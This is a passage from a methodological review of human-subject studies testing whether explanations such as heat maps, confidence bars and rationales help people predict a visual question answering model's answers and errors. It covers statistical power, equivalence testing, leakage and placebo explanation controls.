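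Raw accuracy can also mislead. Before the main experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had 88 untrained workers do failure prediction on 1,000 pairs drawn from a much wider range of questions. The workers were right 59.88% of the time, less than the 61.52% they would have scored by always guessing "correct". They were optimistic, predicting success for 75.46% of the pairs. Together, these figures imply that they predicted success for about 79% of the questions the model answered correctly and about 70% of those it got wrong, so they could tell the two apart slightly. Their accuracy was about 79% on the model's right answers and 30% on its wrong ones, which averages to about 54%. Always guessing "correct" would give 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. A study of failure prediction should report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

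### No measurable effect of explanations

Each worker who received explanations saw one of three kinds described earlier: unlabeled confidence bars, attention maps over both the image and the question, or a Grad-CAM heat map for the model's most probable answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried each kind in three arrangements:

| When workers saw explanations | Feedback in training | Comparison group | What the comparison tests |
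|---|---|---|---|
| In training and test | Yes | Feedback only | Whether explanations help people who are getting to know the model |
| In the test only | No | Neither feedback nor explanations | Whether explanations help newcomers |
| In training only | Yes | Feedback only | Whether people learn something from explanations that they can use later without them |

None of the three kinds of explanation made a statistically significant difference to either task in any arrangement. The earlier version had only the arrangement with explanations throughout, and workers who saw explanations in it did slightly worse at knowledge prediction than workers who had only feedback.

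The researchers offer a possible reason. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and see patterns that did not exist. A heat map has many features, such as the number of bright spots, their size and distance from the edge. Over 50 training images, some feature is bound to coincide with the model's errors by chance, and a worker who adopts it as a rule will make worse guesses on the test. This is an impression from piloting, and the experiment didn't test it. However, one worker who had seen explanations wrote that the model could be looking at the right spot and still guess wrong, with seemingly no rhyme or reason.

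### How much the explanations could have revealed

An explanation can't help people predict errors unless it contains information about them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran an analysis that bears on this, although they did so for another purpose. They built automatic predictors that used different kinds of information to guess whether the model would answer correctly:

| Information available to the predictor | Accuracy in failure prediction |
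|---|---|
| None (always guess "correct") | 58.29% |
| The probability of the top answer, with a single cut-off | 60% |
| How evenly the probability is spread over all answers, with a single cut-off | 60% |
| The five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
| The words of the question and features of the image | 65% |
| The words of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| The probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

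Workers with feedback reached only about 76%, but the researchers warn against drawing any inference from this about the relative abilities of people and software. The neural networks among these predictors learned from about two thirds of the validation data, or roughly 81,000 examples, while workers had 50.

Comparing the predictors with each other is more useful. The confidence bars show the model's five highest probabilities. Even after all that training, the predictor given those probabilities did only about three points better than always guessing "correct". The bars may have failed because they held little useful information, in which case better instructions or more practice wouldn't have helped much. But a person can combine the bars with the picture, which that predictor could not do.

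The Grad-CAM result suggests a different problem, because the maps did contain usable information about errors. The predictor given the map did eight points better than the one given image features. People may not have been able to extract this information from 50 examples, or they may have extracted some of it but the experiment was too small to show the benefit.

In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed showing users the 81% predictor's output, an estimate of how likely the model was to be right. Nobody tested this estimate as an explanation. It might make failures more predictable than any of the three kinds of explanation did, although it would not explain why the model gave its answer.

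### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A non-significant result can mean that the explanations had no effect, or that they had an effect but too few people took part to distinguish it from chance. Readers need to know how many people worked in each condition to judge which is more plausible.

Each condition in the 2018 experiment probably had between 7 and 14 workers. The 2018 article gives only the total, 280, so this range is inferred from the 2017 counts. In 2017, the researchers counted 28 workers in the conditions without explanations and 84 in the arrangement with explanations throughout. If the two arrangements added in 2018 also had 84 workers each, the total is 28 + 3 × 84 = 280, which matches. Dividing the 28 workers between two tasks, each with and without feedback, gives seven per condition, or one for each question. Dividing the 84 among two tasks and three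 kinds of explanation gives 14 per condition. The description of the 28 could also mean two workers per question, which would put 14 in every condition, but the total would then be 308.

The smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect between two equal groups is approximately:

smallest detectable difference = (z for significance + z for power) × SD × √(2/n)

In this formula, n is the number of people in each group, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the group's average. The two z values come from the normal distribution. The usual significance test accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none, which gives a z of 1.96. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which gives a z of 0.84. Even then, as *Replication of null results* points out, the study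 will miss a real effect of the assumed size one time in five.

For illustration, suppose the SD is 11.5 percentage points, which is what Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured for people judging used-car prices with advice from an AI. With ten people per group, the formula gives 2.80 × 11.5 × √(2/10), or about 14 points. Other group sizes give:

| People in each condition | Smallest detectable difference |
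|---|---|
| 7 without explanations, 14 with them | 15 points |
| 10 | 14 points |
| 20 | 10 points |
| 60 | 6 points |
| 83 | 5 points |

(With unequal groups, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) replaces √(2/n).)

The borrowed SD may be too high, because a score based on 50 test images depends less on luck than one based on the 16 cases each person judged in the used-car experiment. It may also be too low, because each VQA worker dealt with only one of seven questions, and some questions were surely harder than others, which spreads the scores out. If workers were equally skilled and the questions equally hard, scores would differ only through luck. With 50 independent guesses per worker and an average accuracy of 76%, the SD would then be √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50), or about 6 points. Even on this generous assumption, a comparison between groups of 7 and 14 could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points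 or more.

The experiment was therefore large enough to show that feedback improves knowledge prediction by 30 points, but the 13-point improvement in failure prediction was near the limit of what it could detect. Assuming an SD of 11.5, if explanations had raised accuracy by 5 points, the comparison would have been significant only about one time in six.

Pooling the three kinds of explanation would put 42 workers in the explanation group but leave only seven in the comparison group, so the smallest detectable difference would fall only from 15 to 13 points. Researchers who compare several explanations with one baseline should put more people in the baseline condition than in any other, since every comparison depends on it.

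Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study with 100 participants will detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. The small study gets a significant result only when its sample leans strongly toward the preferred system, so its significant results overstate the preference. The 13-point gain from feedback in failure prediction could be too high for the same reason.

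Researchers should calculate power before collecting data. Card and colleagues advise against computing it afterwards from the observed effect. They recommend simulation, which can include complications that the formula leaves out. For a VQA study, an experimenter would simulate workers' scores, with realistic differences between people and between questions, and add a gain of, say, 5 points for workers who have explanations. Running the planned significance test on thousands of these simulated datasets shows how often it would detect the gain. If it detects the gain in only 16% of them, the study needs more people.

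In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explanations published between 2012 and 2022 and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis. Even so, 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general.

### Overlapping intervals

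To support their finding of no significant difference, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably. A confidence interval is a range around a measured average that shows how precise the measurement is. According to *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, it is a common mistake to conclude that two averages don't differ significantly because their intervals overlap.

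The difference between two groups' scores can be significant even when their margins of error overlap. Suppose one group scores 70% and another 78%, each give or take 5 points, so that the intervals are 65 to 75 and 73 to 83. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* explains that when two independent errors have equal margins, the margin for the difference is √2 times either one. Here that is about 7 points, so the 8-point difference is significant. The margin is smaller than the sum of the two, 10 points, because both groups are unlikely to be off by the full amount in opposite directions at once.

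The conclusion is safer when the intervals overlap heavily. If each group's average lies inside the other group's interval, and the intervals are equally wide, the difference can't be significant. The 2018 experiment's conclusion is therefore probably right, but reporting the simulation gain itself with a confidence interval would be clearer, because readers could then see how large a benefit or harm remains possible.

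### Showing that an effect is negligible

An experiment can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017) describes a simple way to do this in *Equivalence Tests*. Before collecting data, the experimenter decides on the smallest effect that would matter, such as a simulation gain of 5 points. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the effect as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gain lies between −5 and +5.

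Combining this with an ordinary significance test, which checks whether the 95% interval excludes zero, gives four possible outcomes. The intervals here are invented:

| 90% interval for the gain | 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 to +4.0 | −3.7 to +4.7 | Any effect is negligible |
| +1.0 to +4.0 | +0.7 to +4.3 | Explanations help, but too little to matter |
| +2.0 to +12.0 | +1.0 to +13.0 | Explanations help, perhaps by a worthwhile amount |
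| −7.0 to +11.0 | −8.7 to +12.7 | Undetermined |

Both the top and bottom rows would count as "no significant difference" under a significance test alone, although only the top row is conclusive. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect.

The comparisons in the 2018 experiment almost certainly belong in the bottom row. With groups of 7 and 14 and an SD of 11.5, the 90% interval would extend about 9 points in each direction even if the two groups had scored the same, so the data could not have ruled out a gain of 5 points. The abstract nevertheless states that explanations do not make the model more predictable. It would be more accurate to conclude that feedback had a large effect and that any effect of the explanations was too small for this experiment to detect. Chandrasekaran's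 doctoral thesis, *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language* (2019), presents evidence that explanations can help laypeople work with a neural network toward a shared goal.

By Lakens's formula, an experiment needs about 91 people per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect lies within 5 points of zero, if the SD is 11.5 and the true effect is zero. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple that number. An experimenter who only wants to know whether explanations provide a worthwhile benefit can drop the test for harm, and then needs only about 66 people per condition for the 5-point margin. This would leave open whether explanations make predictions worse, and the remark about overfitting is a reason to keep both tests.

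The margin should reflect what users would gain. When neither theory nor practical need determines it, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researchers have the resources to detect. With ten people per condition, that could mean dismissing a 14-point improvement as negligible, which few developers would accept.

### Repeating the experiment with a current model

The experiment's design is less dated than the model, which is from 2016. In informal tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people's ability to predict one VQA model carried over to another, but both models were from that period. Workers in the 2018 experiment learned the model's simple habits, such as answering "no" by default, and current vision-language models may not have habits that people can pick up from 50 examples.

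A more basic problem is that high model accuracy leaves little room to improve failure prediction. If a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, someone who always guesses "correct" also scores 95%, and a perfect predictor scores only 5 points more. Fifty test images would contain two or three errors, and the training phase would offer just as few. The experimenter therefore has to include more errors than would occur naturally. If half of the test items are errors, always guessing "correct" scores only 50%, which leaves room to measure an improvement.

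Knowledge prediction needs different changes. A model that writes free text has no list of 1,000 answers for a drop-down menu, so the experimenter must either offer a few candidate answers or decide which wordings count as a match. If the model's answer to the same question varies between runs, the experimenter should record one answer per item in advance or have people predict the most frequent one. Random images would no longer serve their original purpose, because a current model asked about the umbrella in a picture of an empty kitchen may reply that there is no umbrella. A participant who expects a sensible answer would predict that reply without having learned anything about the model.

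## Later experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations helped people in several other VQA experiments. Park and colleagues published one in 2018, the same year as the null result. Overlapping teams at the research institute SRI International and the University of California, San Diego published the rest between 2019 and 2021, so those results don't independently confirm one another.

### Guessing with the correct answer in view

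Park and colleagues built PJ-X, a model that gives a written rationale and a heat map with each answer. They asked people to guess whether the model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the image, the question and the correct answer, but not the model's answer. The model answered about half of the questions correctly, so always guessing "correct" would score about 50%. They ran the same test on a related task, in which the model names the activity in a photograph.

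| Explanation | Accuracy, VQA | Accuracy, activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| From a version trained on image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| From a version that writes text without an attention map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| From the full PJ-X model | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full explanations raised accuracy by 12.5 points for VQA and 29 points for activities. Park and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor a significance test. All eight percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 judgments per condition. If that is right and the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the VQA gain runs from about 3 to 22 points, so the gain is probably not just chance.

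The improvement may, however, be due to leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer to be predicted. PJ-X writes its rationale to justify whichever answer it has chosen, right or wrong. Suppose the question is "Is the water calm?", the correct answer on the screen is "yes", and the rationale mentions waves and foam. The participant can infer that the model answered "no" and was therefore wrong, without understanding how the model works. Participants would have scored close to 100% if they had been shown the model's answer, so a rationale that partly reveals it should also raise their scores, though by less.

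The larger gain for activities fits this account, because rationales for activities come close to naming the answer. In one example, the model answers "mowing lawn" because the man is pushing a lawn mower. The VQA results fit less well. Text without an attention map should leak the answer about as much as text with one, yet it added only 4 points. The heat maps may have helped, or the full model may have written clearer text, but nobody in this test saw a heat map alone.

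Hiding the correct answer would not solve the problem, since people can usually see for themselves whether the water is calm. The difference from the 2018 null result comes more from the explanations, because the heat maps and unlabeled confidence bars used in 2018 don't state the model's answer.

### An hour of predictions with feedback

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, had 90 people predict whether a VQA model would answer correctly. Fifteen of them, the control group, saw only images and questions. The other 75 alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and five without. They worked in five groups of 15, each with different explanations:

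- an attention map
- an attention map that participants could redraw to see whether the model's answer changed
- a map that highlighted whole objects
- a combination of boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and text
- all of these kinds of explanation

After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the model's five most likely answers with their probabilities. The researchers left out yes/no and counting questions.

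All five groups predicted more accurately overall than the control group. The difference was significant where the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not where it was right (p = 0.061). Alipour and colleagues therefore report that explanations helped especially with the model's errors. However, to establish that the benefit was larger for errors, they would have had to test the difference between the two gains.

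Explanations could also have made people more pessimistic without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Pessimism alone improves predictions about errors. The rise in overall accuracy counts against this possibility but doesn't rule it out, because people who start out too optimistic can become more accurate just by becoming more pessimistic.

The significance test has a more basic problem. It was a chi-squared test on 10,513 trials, which assumes that the trials are independent. But trials by the same person resemble each other, since some people are better at the task than others. A standard correction is:

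effective number of trials = number of trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are across trials. If people's underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 7 points, ρ would be about 0.02. The control group's 4,124 trials, about 275 per person, would carry about as much information as 640 independent trials. Applying the correction to all groups would raise the overall p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.08. The true value of ρ is unknown, but the published p-values clearly overstate the evidence.

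The control group also worked much faster, completing five times as many trials in sessions of up to an hour as people who saw every kind of explanation, who averaged 56. The extra feedback should have helped the control group learn, but the extra trials may also have tired them. People who saw explanations had to rate each one before predicting, and that pause may have made them think harder about the question.

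Some of the explanations also contained information that didn't come from the model. The boxes, diagrams and text were based on Visual Genome, a dataset of images that people had annotated by hand, and the model's attention determined only which annotations a participant saw. Participants might therefore have predicted better because the text clarified the picture.

The helpfulness ratings call for the same caution as those in the rating studies. Explanations that participants had rated as more helpful went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but less accurate ones when it was wrong. This would happen if people took a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer was correct.

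People who saw every kind of explanation were no more accurate than the other groups, and in interviews some said they were overwhelmed or that the explanations conflicted. Those who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other explanation groups but less accurate on average.

### Ranking what a model is good at

In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), Alipour, Ray and colleagues tested whether attention maps help people learn which kinds of question a model answers well. They used an older model, SVQA, and a newer one, SOBERT. For each model, ten people saw attention maps and ten did not.

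Each participant completed 100 trials in 25 blocks of four. Each block had one question about an action, one about an attribute such as color, one about an object and one about a count. In every trial, participants saw the model's five most likely answers with their probabilities, and those in the explanation groups saw the attention map first. After each block, all participants ranked the four questions by how well the model seemed to understand them. The researchers correlated these rankings with the order of the model's actual accuracy and averaged the results over the last few blocks.

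| | SVQA | SOBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on actions | 81.21% | 88.35% |
| Accuracy on attributes | 70.83% | 86.63% |
| Accuracy on objects | 64.46% | 71.84% |
| Accuracy on counts | 45.78% | 60.14% |
| Final correlation without attention maps | 0.757 | 0.611 |
| Final correlation with attention maps | 0.805 | 0.921 |

A ranking of four items is a coarse measure. With the usual rank correlation, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a ranking with two adjacent items swapped scores 0.8, with nothing in between. The gain of 0.048 for SVQA amounts to about one fewer swap in every four rankings, and the gain of 0.310 for SOBERT to about one and a half fewer swaps per ranking.

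The larger gain depends partly on a low baseline. The two groups that saw no attention maps differed by 0.146, three times the gain that SVQA's maps produced. SOBERT may be harder to rank, because its accuracy on actions and attributes differs by less than two points. In a sample of 25 examples of each, it would do at least as well on attributes as on actions about half the time. But the ten people in its baseline group may also have been worse at the task, which would exaggerate the benefit of the maps.

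The rankings may also be an imperfect measure of what participants knew about the model. The true order is the same for both models, so someone who assumed that counting is hard would get part of it right without seeing either model. Participants also ranked the questions they had just seen. If the model counted correctly in one block but got the action wrong, a participant who reported that accurately would score lower.

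Alipour and colleagues compared the groups with t-tests, which gave p = 0.07 for SVQA and p = 0.000000037 for SOBERT. They don't state whether each data point was a person, a block or a single ranking. If each person contributed one score, the two SOBERT groups would have to differ by about four standard deviations to produce such a small p-value, which would be extraordinary. If all 250 rankings in each group were treated as independent, a difference of half a standard deviation would be enough. The second possibility is more plausible, and in that case the t-test would overstate the evidence in the same way as the chi-squared test did.

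The researchers also fitted learning curves to the correlations. SOBERT's curve with attention maps levels off at 1.0, which would mean that participants eventually rank perfectly. But 1.0 is the upper limit the researchers set for the fit, so this is an extrapolation, not an observed result.

### A guessing game with a machine partner

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested explanations in a game similar to Twenty Questions. The VQA model has a secret image, and the player tries to identify it by asking the model questions. The model's answers may be wrong, so the player has to decide which to believe. In the controlled version of the experiment, 69 crowd workers played 1,469 games.

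Players won more often when the explanation consisted of related questions and the model's answers to them. Attention maps alone did not help. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, Müller (2024) notes that the maps in this game helped only when players rated them excellent, and that poorly rated maps made players do worse. But better maps may not have caused the wins, since players may have given high ratings in games where the model's answers were good anyway.

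Related questions can help by giving the player a reason to doubt the model, for example if it says that the picture shows a beach but also that there is no sand or water. They can also help because each extra answer is another clue about the secret image. To separate these effects, a control group would need the same number of extra answers about unrelated matters. The player can also win without predicting anything the model will say, so the game measures teamwork more than predictability.

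In another version, players could choose when to see explanations. This is closer to ordinary use, but games with and without explanations may then differ in other ways, such as how difficult the player found the game.

### Error maps and altered images

Two experiments from 2021 tested explanations designed to overcome the weaknesses of attention maps. To find out why the maps had not helped, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, first measured how closely they matched the regions people look at to answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map covered relevant parts of the image, but the maps did so almost as often for wrong answers as for right ones.

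The researchers therefore added an error map. They trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, which it did correctly about 70% of the time, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the image behind a prediction of failure. Separate groups of workers then guessed whether the VQA model would be right:

| Explanation | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
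|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention map selected for helpfulness, and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Attention map trained to resemble human attention, and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Ordinary attention maps again made no difference. With error maps, overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, mostly because people anticipated more of the model's failures. In their abstract, Ray and colleagues report a 30% improvement, which doesn't match these figures. They also changed the attention maps when they added the error maps, and no group saw the new attention maps alone, so the gain may not be due to the error maps.

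*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) used examples of the model's behavior as explanations. Participants saw the model's answer to a question about one image, then predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for another. Before predicting, some also saw its answers for two more images, which were either versions of the original image with an object removed or other photographs with a different right answer.

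Accuracy, averaged equally over the model's right and wrong answers, was 58.01% with no extra examples and 64.86% with the different photographs. But two random images with random questions raised it to 62.28%, so most of the gain came from seeing more of the model's behavior and only 2.6 points from the choice of examples. With the different photographs, accuracy rose from 70.42% to 85.88% when the model was right but fell slightly, from 45.60% to 43.84%, when it was wrong.

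Removing objects gave 63.81% when the researchers chose the objects based on where people look, but 59.98% when they chose them based on the model's attention. This experiment was much larger than the others. Most groups made about 5,500 predictions at 20 per session, which implies roughly 280 sessions per group.

### Comparing the designs with the 2018 null result

| Experiment | Explanation | Visible before the prediction | Feedback | Sample | Outcome |
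|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018 | Confidence bars, attention maps or Grad-CAM | Neither the correct answer nor the model's | In training only, or none | 280 people, probably 7 to 14 per condition | No significant effect |
| Park and colleagues, 2018 | Rationale and heat map | Correct answer | None described | Not reported | 57.5% → 70.0% |
| Ray and colleagues, guessing game, 2019 | Attention maps or related questions and answers | Model's answers | Model's answers during the game | 69 people | More wins with related questions, but not with attention maps alone |
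| Alipour and colleagues, predicting correctness, 2020 | Maps, boxes, diagrams and text | Neither | After every prediction | 15 people per group | Higher accuracy, significant only for the model's errors |
| Alipour and colleagues, ranking question types, 2020 | Attention maps | Model's five most likely answers | Model's answers in every trial | 10 people per group | 0.757 → 0.805 and 0.611 → 0.921 |
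| Ray and colleagues, error maps, 2021 | Attention maps, with or without error maps | Neither | None described | 2,250 to 3,960 predictions per group | No gain from ordinary attention maps; about 3 points with error maps |
| Alipour and colleagues, altered images, 2021 | Model's answers for two more images | Model's answer for another image | None described | About 280 sessions in most groups | 58.01% → 64.86% at best |

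These results may not conflict. The 2018 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 15 points, so it would probably have missed gains as small as the 3 to 7 points found in 2021. The 2020 experiments had similarly small groups, but their significance tests may have treated many responses from one person as independent, which makes a significant result much easier to obtain.

The type of explanation probably matters too. Attention maps alone did not help in 2018, in the guessing game or in the error map experiment. In most of the experiments with gains, people received more than an attention map: a rationale, related answers, a prediction of failure or further examples. These provide more information about the model's answers than a map of the image regions it attended to. The main exceptions are the two experiments from 2020, in which attention maps alone seemed to help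 but the statistical evidence is weak. Heat maps have a mixed record outside VQA as well. Müller counted 47 studies that compared heat maps with no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 70.2% found no effect in at least one, and 29.8% found harm.

The researchers did not test the other differences separately. None compared the same rationales with and without the correct answer on screen, stopped feedback for only half of the participants, or varied the mix of questions. In the 2018 experiment, each worker had a single question, so feedback alone may have taught people the model's habits and left little for explanations to add. In the 2020 experiment on predicting correctness, participants faced thousands of different combinations of image and question, so an explanation of the specific case could have been more useful.

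## Controlling for familiarity and presentation

People who see explanations may predict a model better for reasons unrelated to the explanations' content. They may have had more practice, or already known more about such models. They may also have responded to the explanations' length or layout, or to receiving any explanation at all.

### Familiarity with the model

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report an anecdotal test in the appendix to their 2018 article. They gave a shorter version of the failure prediction task, without feedback, to a VQA researcher and to a computer vision researcher who did not work on VQA. The VQA researcher was right 80% of the time and the other researcher 60%. Two people are weak evidence, and even if each had judged 50 images, chance alone would give the 20-point gap a margin of error of about 18 points. But someone who knows how VQA models tend to fail plausibly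 predicts their failures better from the start, and a gap of that size could hide, or be mistaken for, most of the gains in the previous section. Experimenters who recruit students or colleagues should therefore ask about prior experience with such models and assign people to conditions at random.

There is better evidence for the effect of practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 people learn to predict how image classifiers would label pictures. In one task, the model sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. Each person went through three rounds, studying five leaves with the model's labels in each round and then predicting its labels for seven new leaves. Some groups also saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. These are the results for one kind of heat map, known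 as saliency:

| Prediction accuracy, leaf task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Model's labels and heat maps | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| Difference | 13.1 points | 11.9 points | 3.8 points |

People who never saw a heat map still improved by 8.5 points. If the same people had done the first round without heat maps and the second with them, their accuracy might have risen from 70% to 89%, and practice would have accounted for about a third of the increase. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for always putting the round with explanations second.

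The size of the benefit also depends on when the experimenter measures it. The heat maps may mainly have helped people learn faster, since the other group had nearly caught up by the third round. But with about 30 people per group, each difference in the table is uncertain by roughly 8 points.

Five controls deal with familiarity:

| Control | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every group sees the same number of examples | A group does better because it had more practice |
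| One group gets feedback but no explanations | Explanations get the credit for what people learned from feedback |
| Each condition has new participants | People use what they learned in another condition |
| Items appear in random order | A run of easy items at the end looks like learning |
| The experimenter records accuracy over time | Faster learning looks the same as better understanding |

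The 2018 experiment had the first three, and its feedback-only group was essential because feedback had such a large effect. In their experiment on ranking question types, Alipour and colleagues showed the four questions in each block in random order and reported how quickly people's rankings improved.

Equal exposure is hard to arrange because explanations take time to read. If sessions have a fixed length, people without explanations see more examples, as happened in the 2020 experiment on predicting correctness. If everyone sees the same number of examples, people with explanations spend longer on each picture and may notice more in it. It is usually better to fix the number of examples and record the time, because the experimenter can then check whether slower participants were also more accurate.

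### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but conveys nothing about how the model reached its answer. The idea comes from a psychology experiment at a library photocopier, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher with a few pages to copy asked to go ahead of other people. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told people nothing new, 93% still agreed.

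Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, used it to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got real explanations, such as that the app uses age, weight and height to calculate how many calories a person needs. The placebo group read that the app needed these details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

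| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The difference in stated trust between the placebo group and the group without explanations is too large to attribute to chance, even with ten people per group, but the difference in their choices could be due to chance (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.09). The placebo also had some content, because it promised users the best result if they followed the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad explained that they wanted the best result, so the promise may have persuaded them whether or not it came with a reason. Experimenters should check their placebos for such claims.

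With a placebo group as well as a group without explanations, an experimenter can split the total effect in two:

explanation − nothing = (placebo − nothing) + (explanation − placebo)

The first difference on the right is the effect of getting any explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. Either can be negative. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, described earlier, a third group practiced without explanations. All three groups saw the best filing ages after each practice decision.

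| Average error in years | Practice | Test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Usable explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

On the test, participants given usable explanations did 0.53 years better than those given the placebo (p = 0.0025), but their 0.35-year advantage over those given no explanation was not significant (p = 0.073). They earned significantly larger bonuses than either of the other groups. An equivalence test showed that the placebo and no-explanation groups differed by less than half a year. The placebo group still did slightly worse, so usable explanations would have looked better in a study that compared them only with a placebo than in one that compared them only with no explanation.

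In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers argue that comparing explanations with no explanation is flawed because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. But in the Social Security experiment, people in the placebo group were no more satisfied with the practice than people who got no explanation.

### Placebos for pictures

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the age of a person in a photograph. In most conditions, people also saw a model's estimate. Some saw a heat map too, which came from that model, from another model that had learned to use the background, or from a program that put random blobs near the edge of the picture. The estimate was the same whichever heat map they saw.

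| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and genuine heat map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and other model's heat map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random heat map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

The model's age estimates improved people's accuracy, but the kind of heat map shown made no significant difference to accuracy or to how closely people followed the estimates. Average error was the same when the model was given a name and a face as when people saw genuine heat maps. People rated the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, and the random ones 4.71. One participant said the AI had done a poor job of recognizing faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct". Chu and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of a year, so the genuine maps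 may still have had a smaller benefit.

To test whether heat maps help simply because people pay more attention when they get one, Colin and colleagues gave a placebo group heat maps that depended only on the picture, not on the model. In one task, people had to discover that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background. Over the three rounds, the placebo group's accuracy averaged 0.95 times that of the group without heat maps, while the Grad-CAM group's averaged 1.34 times. The benefit of Grad-CAM therefore came from what the maps showed. The evidence is thin for their conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. In the leaf task, the placebo group did about 2% better than the group without heat maps.

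Poor explanations can also reduce trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Since a placebo explanation can raise or lower trust, experimenters need to measure its effect instead of assuming it.

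### Choosing a placebo

Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found that most experiments compared explanations only with no explanation, and they suggest using uninformative or even random explanations as the baseline instead. Shymanski and colleagues disagree about random explanations, which they group with misleading and false ones in a separate category that is generally unsuitable as a baseline.

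The objection is sound if a random explanation is the only baseline. A random heat map can draw attention away from the part of the picture that matters, so a genuine map might do better only because it distracts people less. Comparing both with a group that sees no explanations would show whether this is the case. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a baseline without explanations. For studies that compare several explanations, it also recommends a second baseline, such as random explanations.

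For VQA, a heat map taken from another image makes a reasonable placebo because it has the same colors and smoothness as a real one. A rationale taken from another image is often obviously mismatched, since "because the cat is asleep" can't explain the color of a hydrant. A vague sentence such as "because of the colors visible in the picture" works better if the experimenter pads it to the usual length. But it won't reveal the model's answer, as a real rationale may, so a difference in results between the two could still be due to this leakage.

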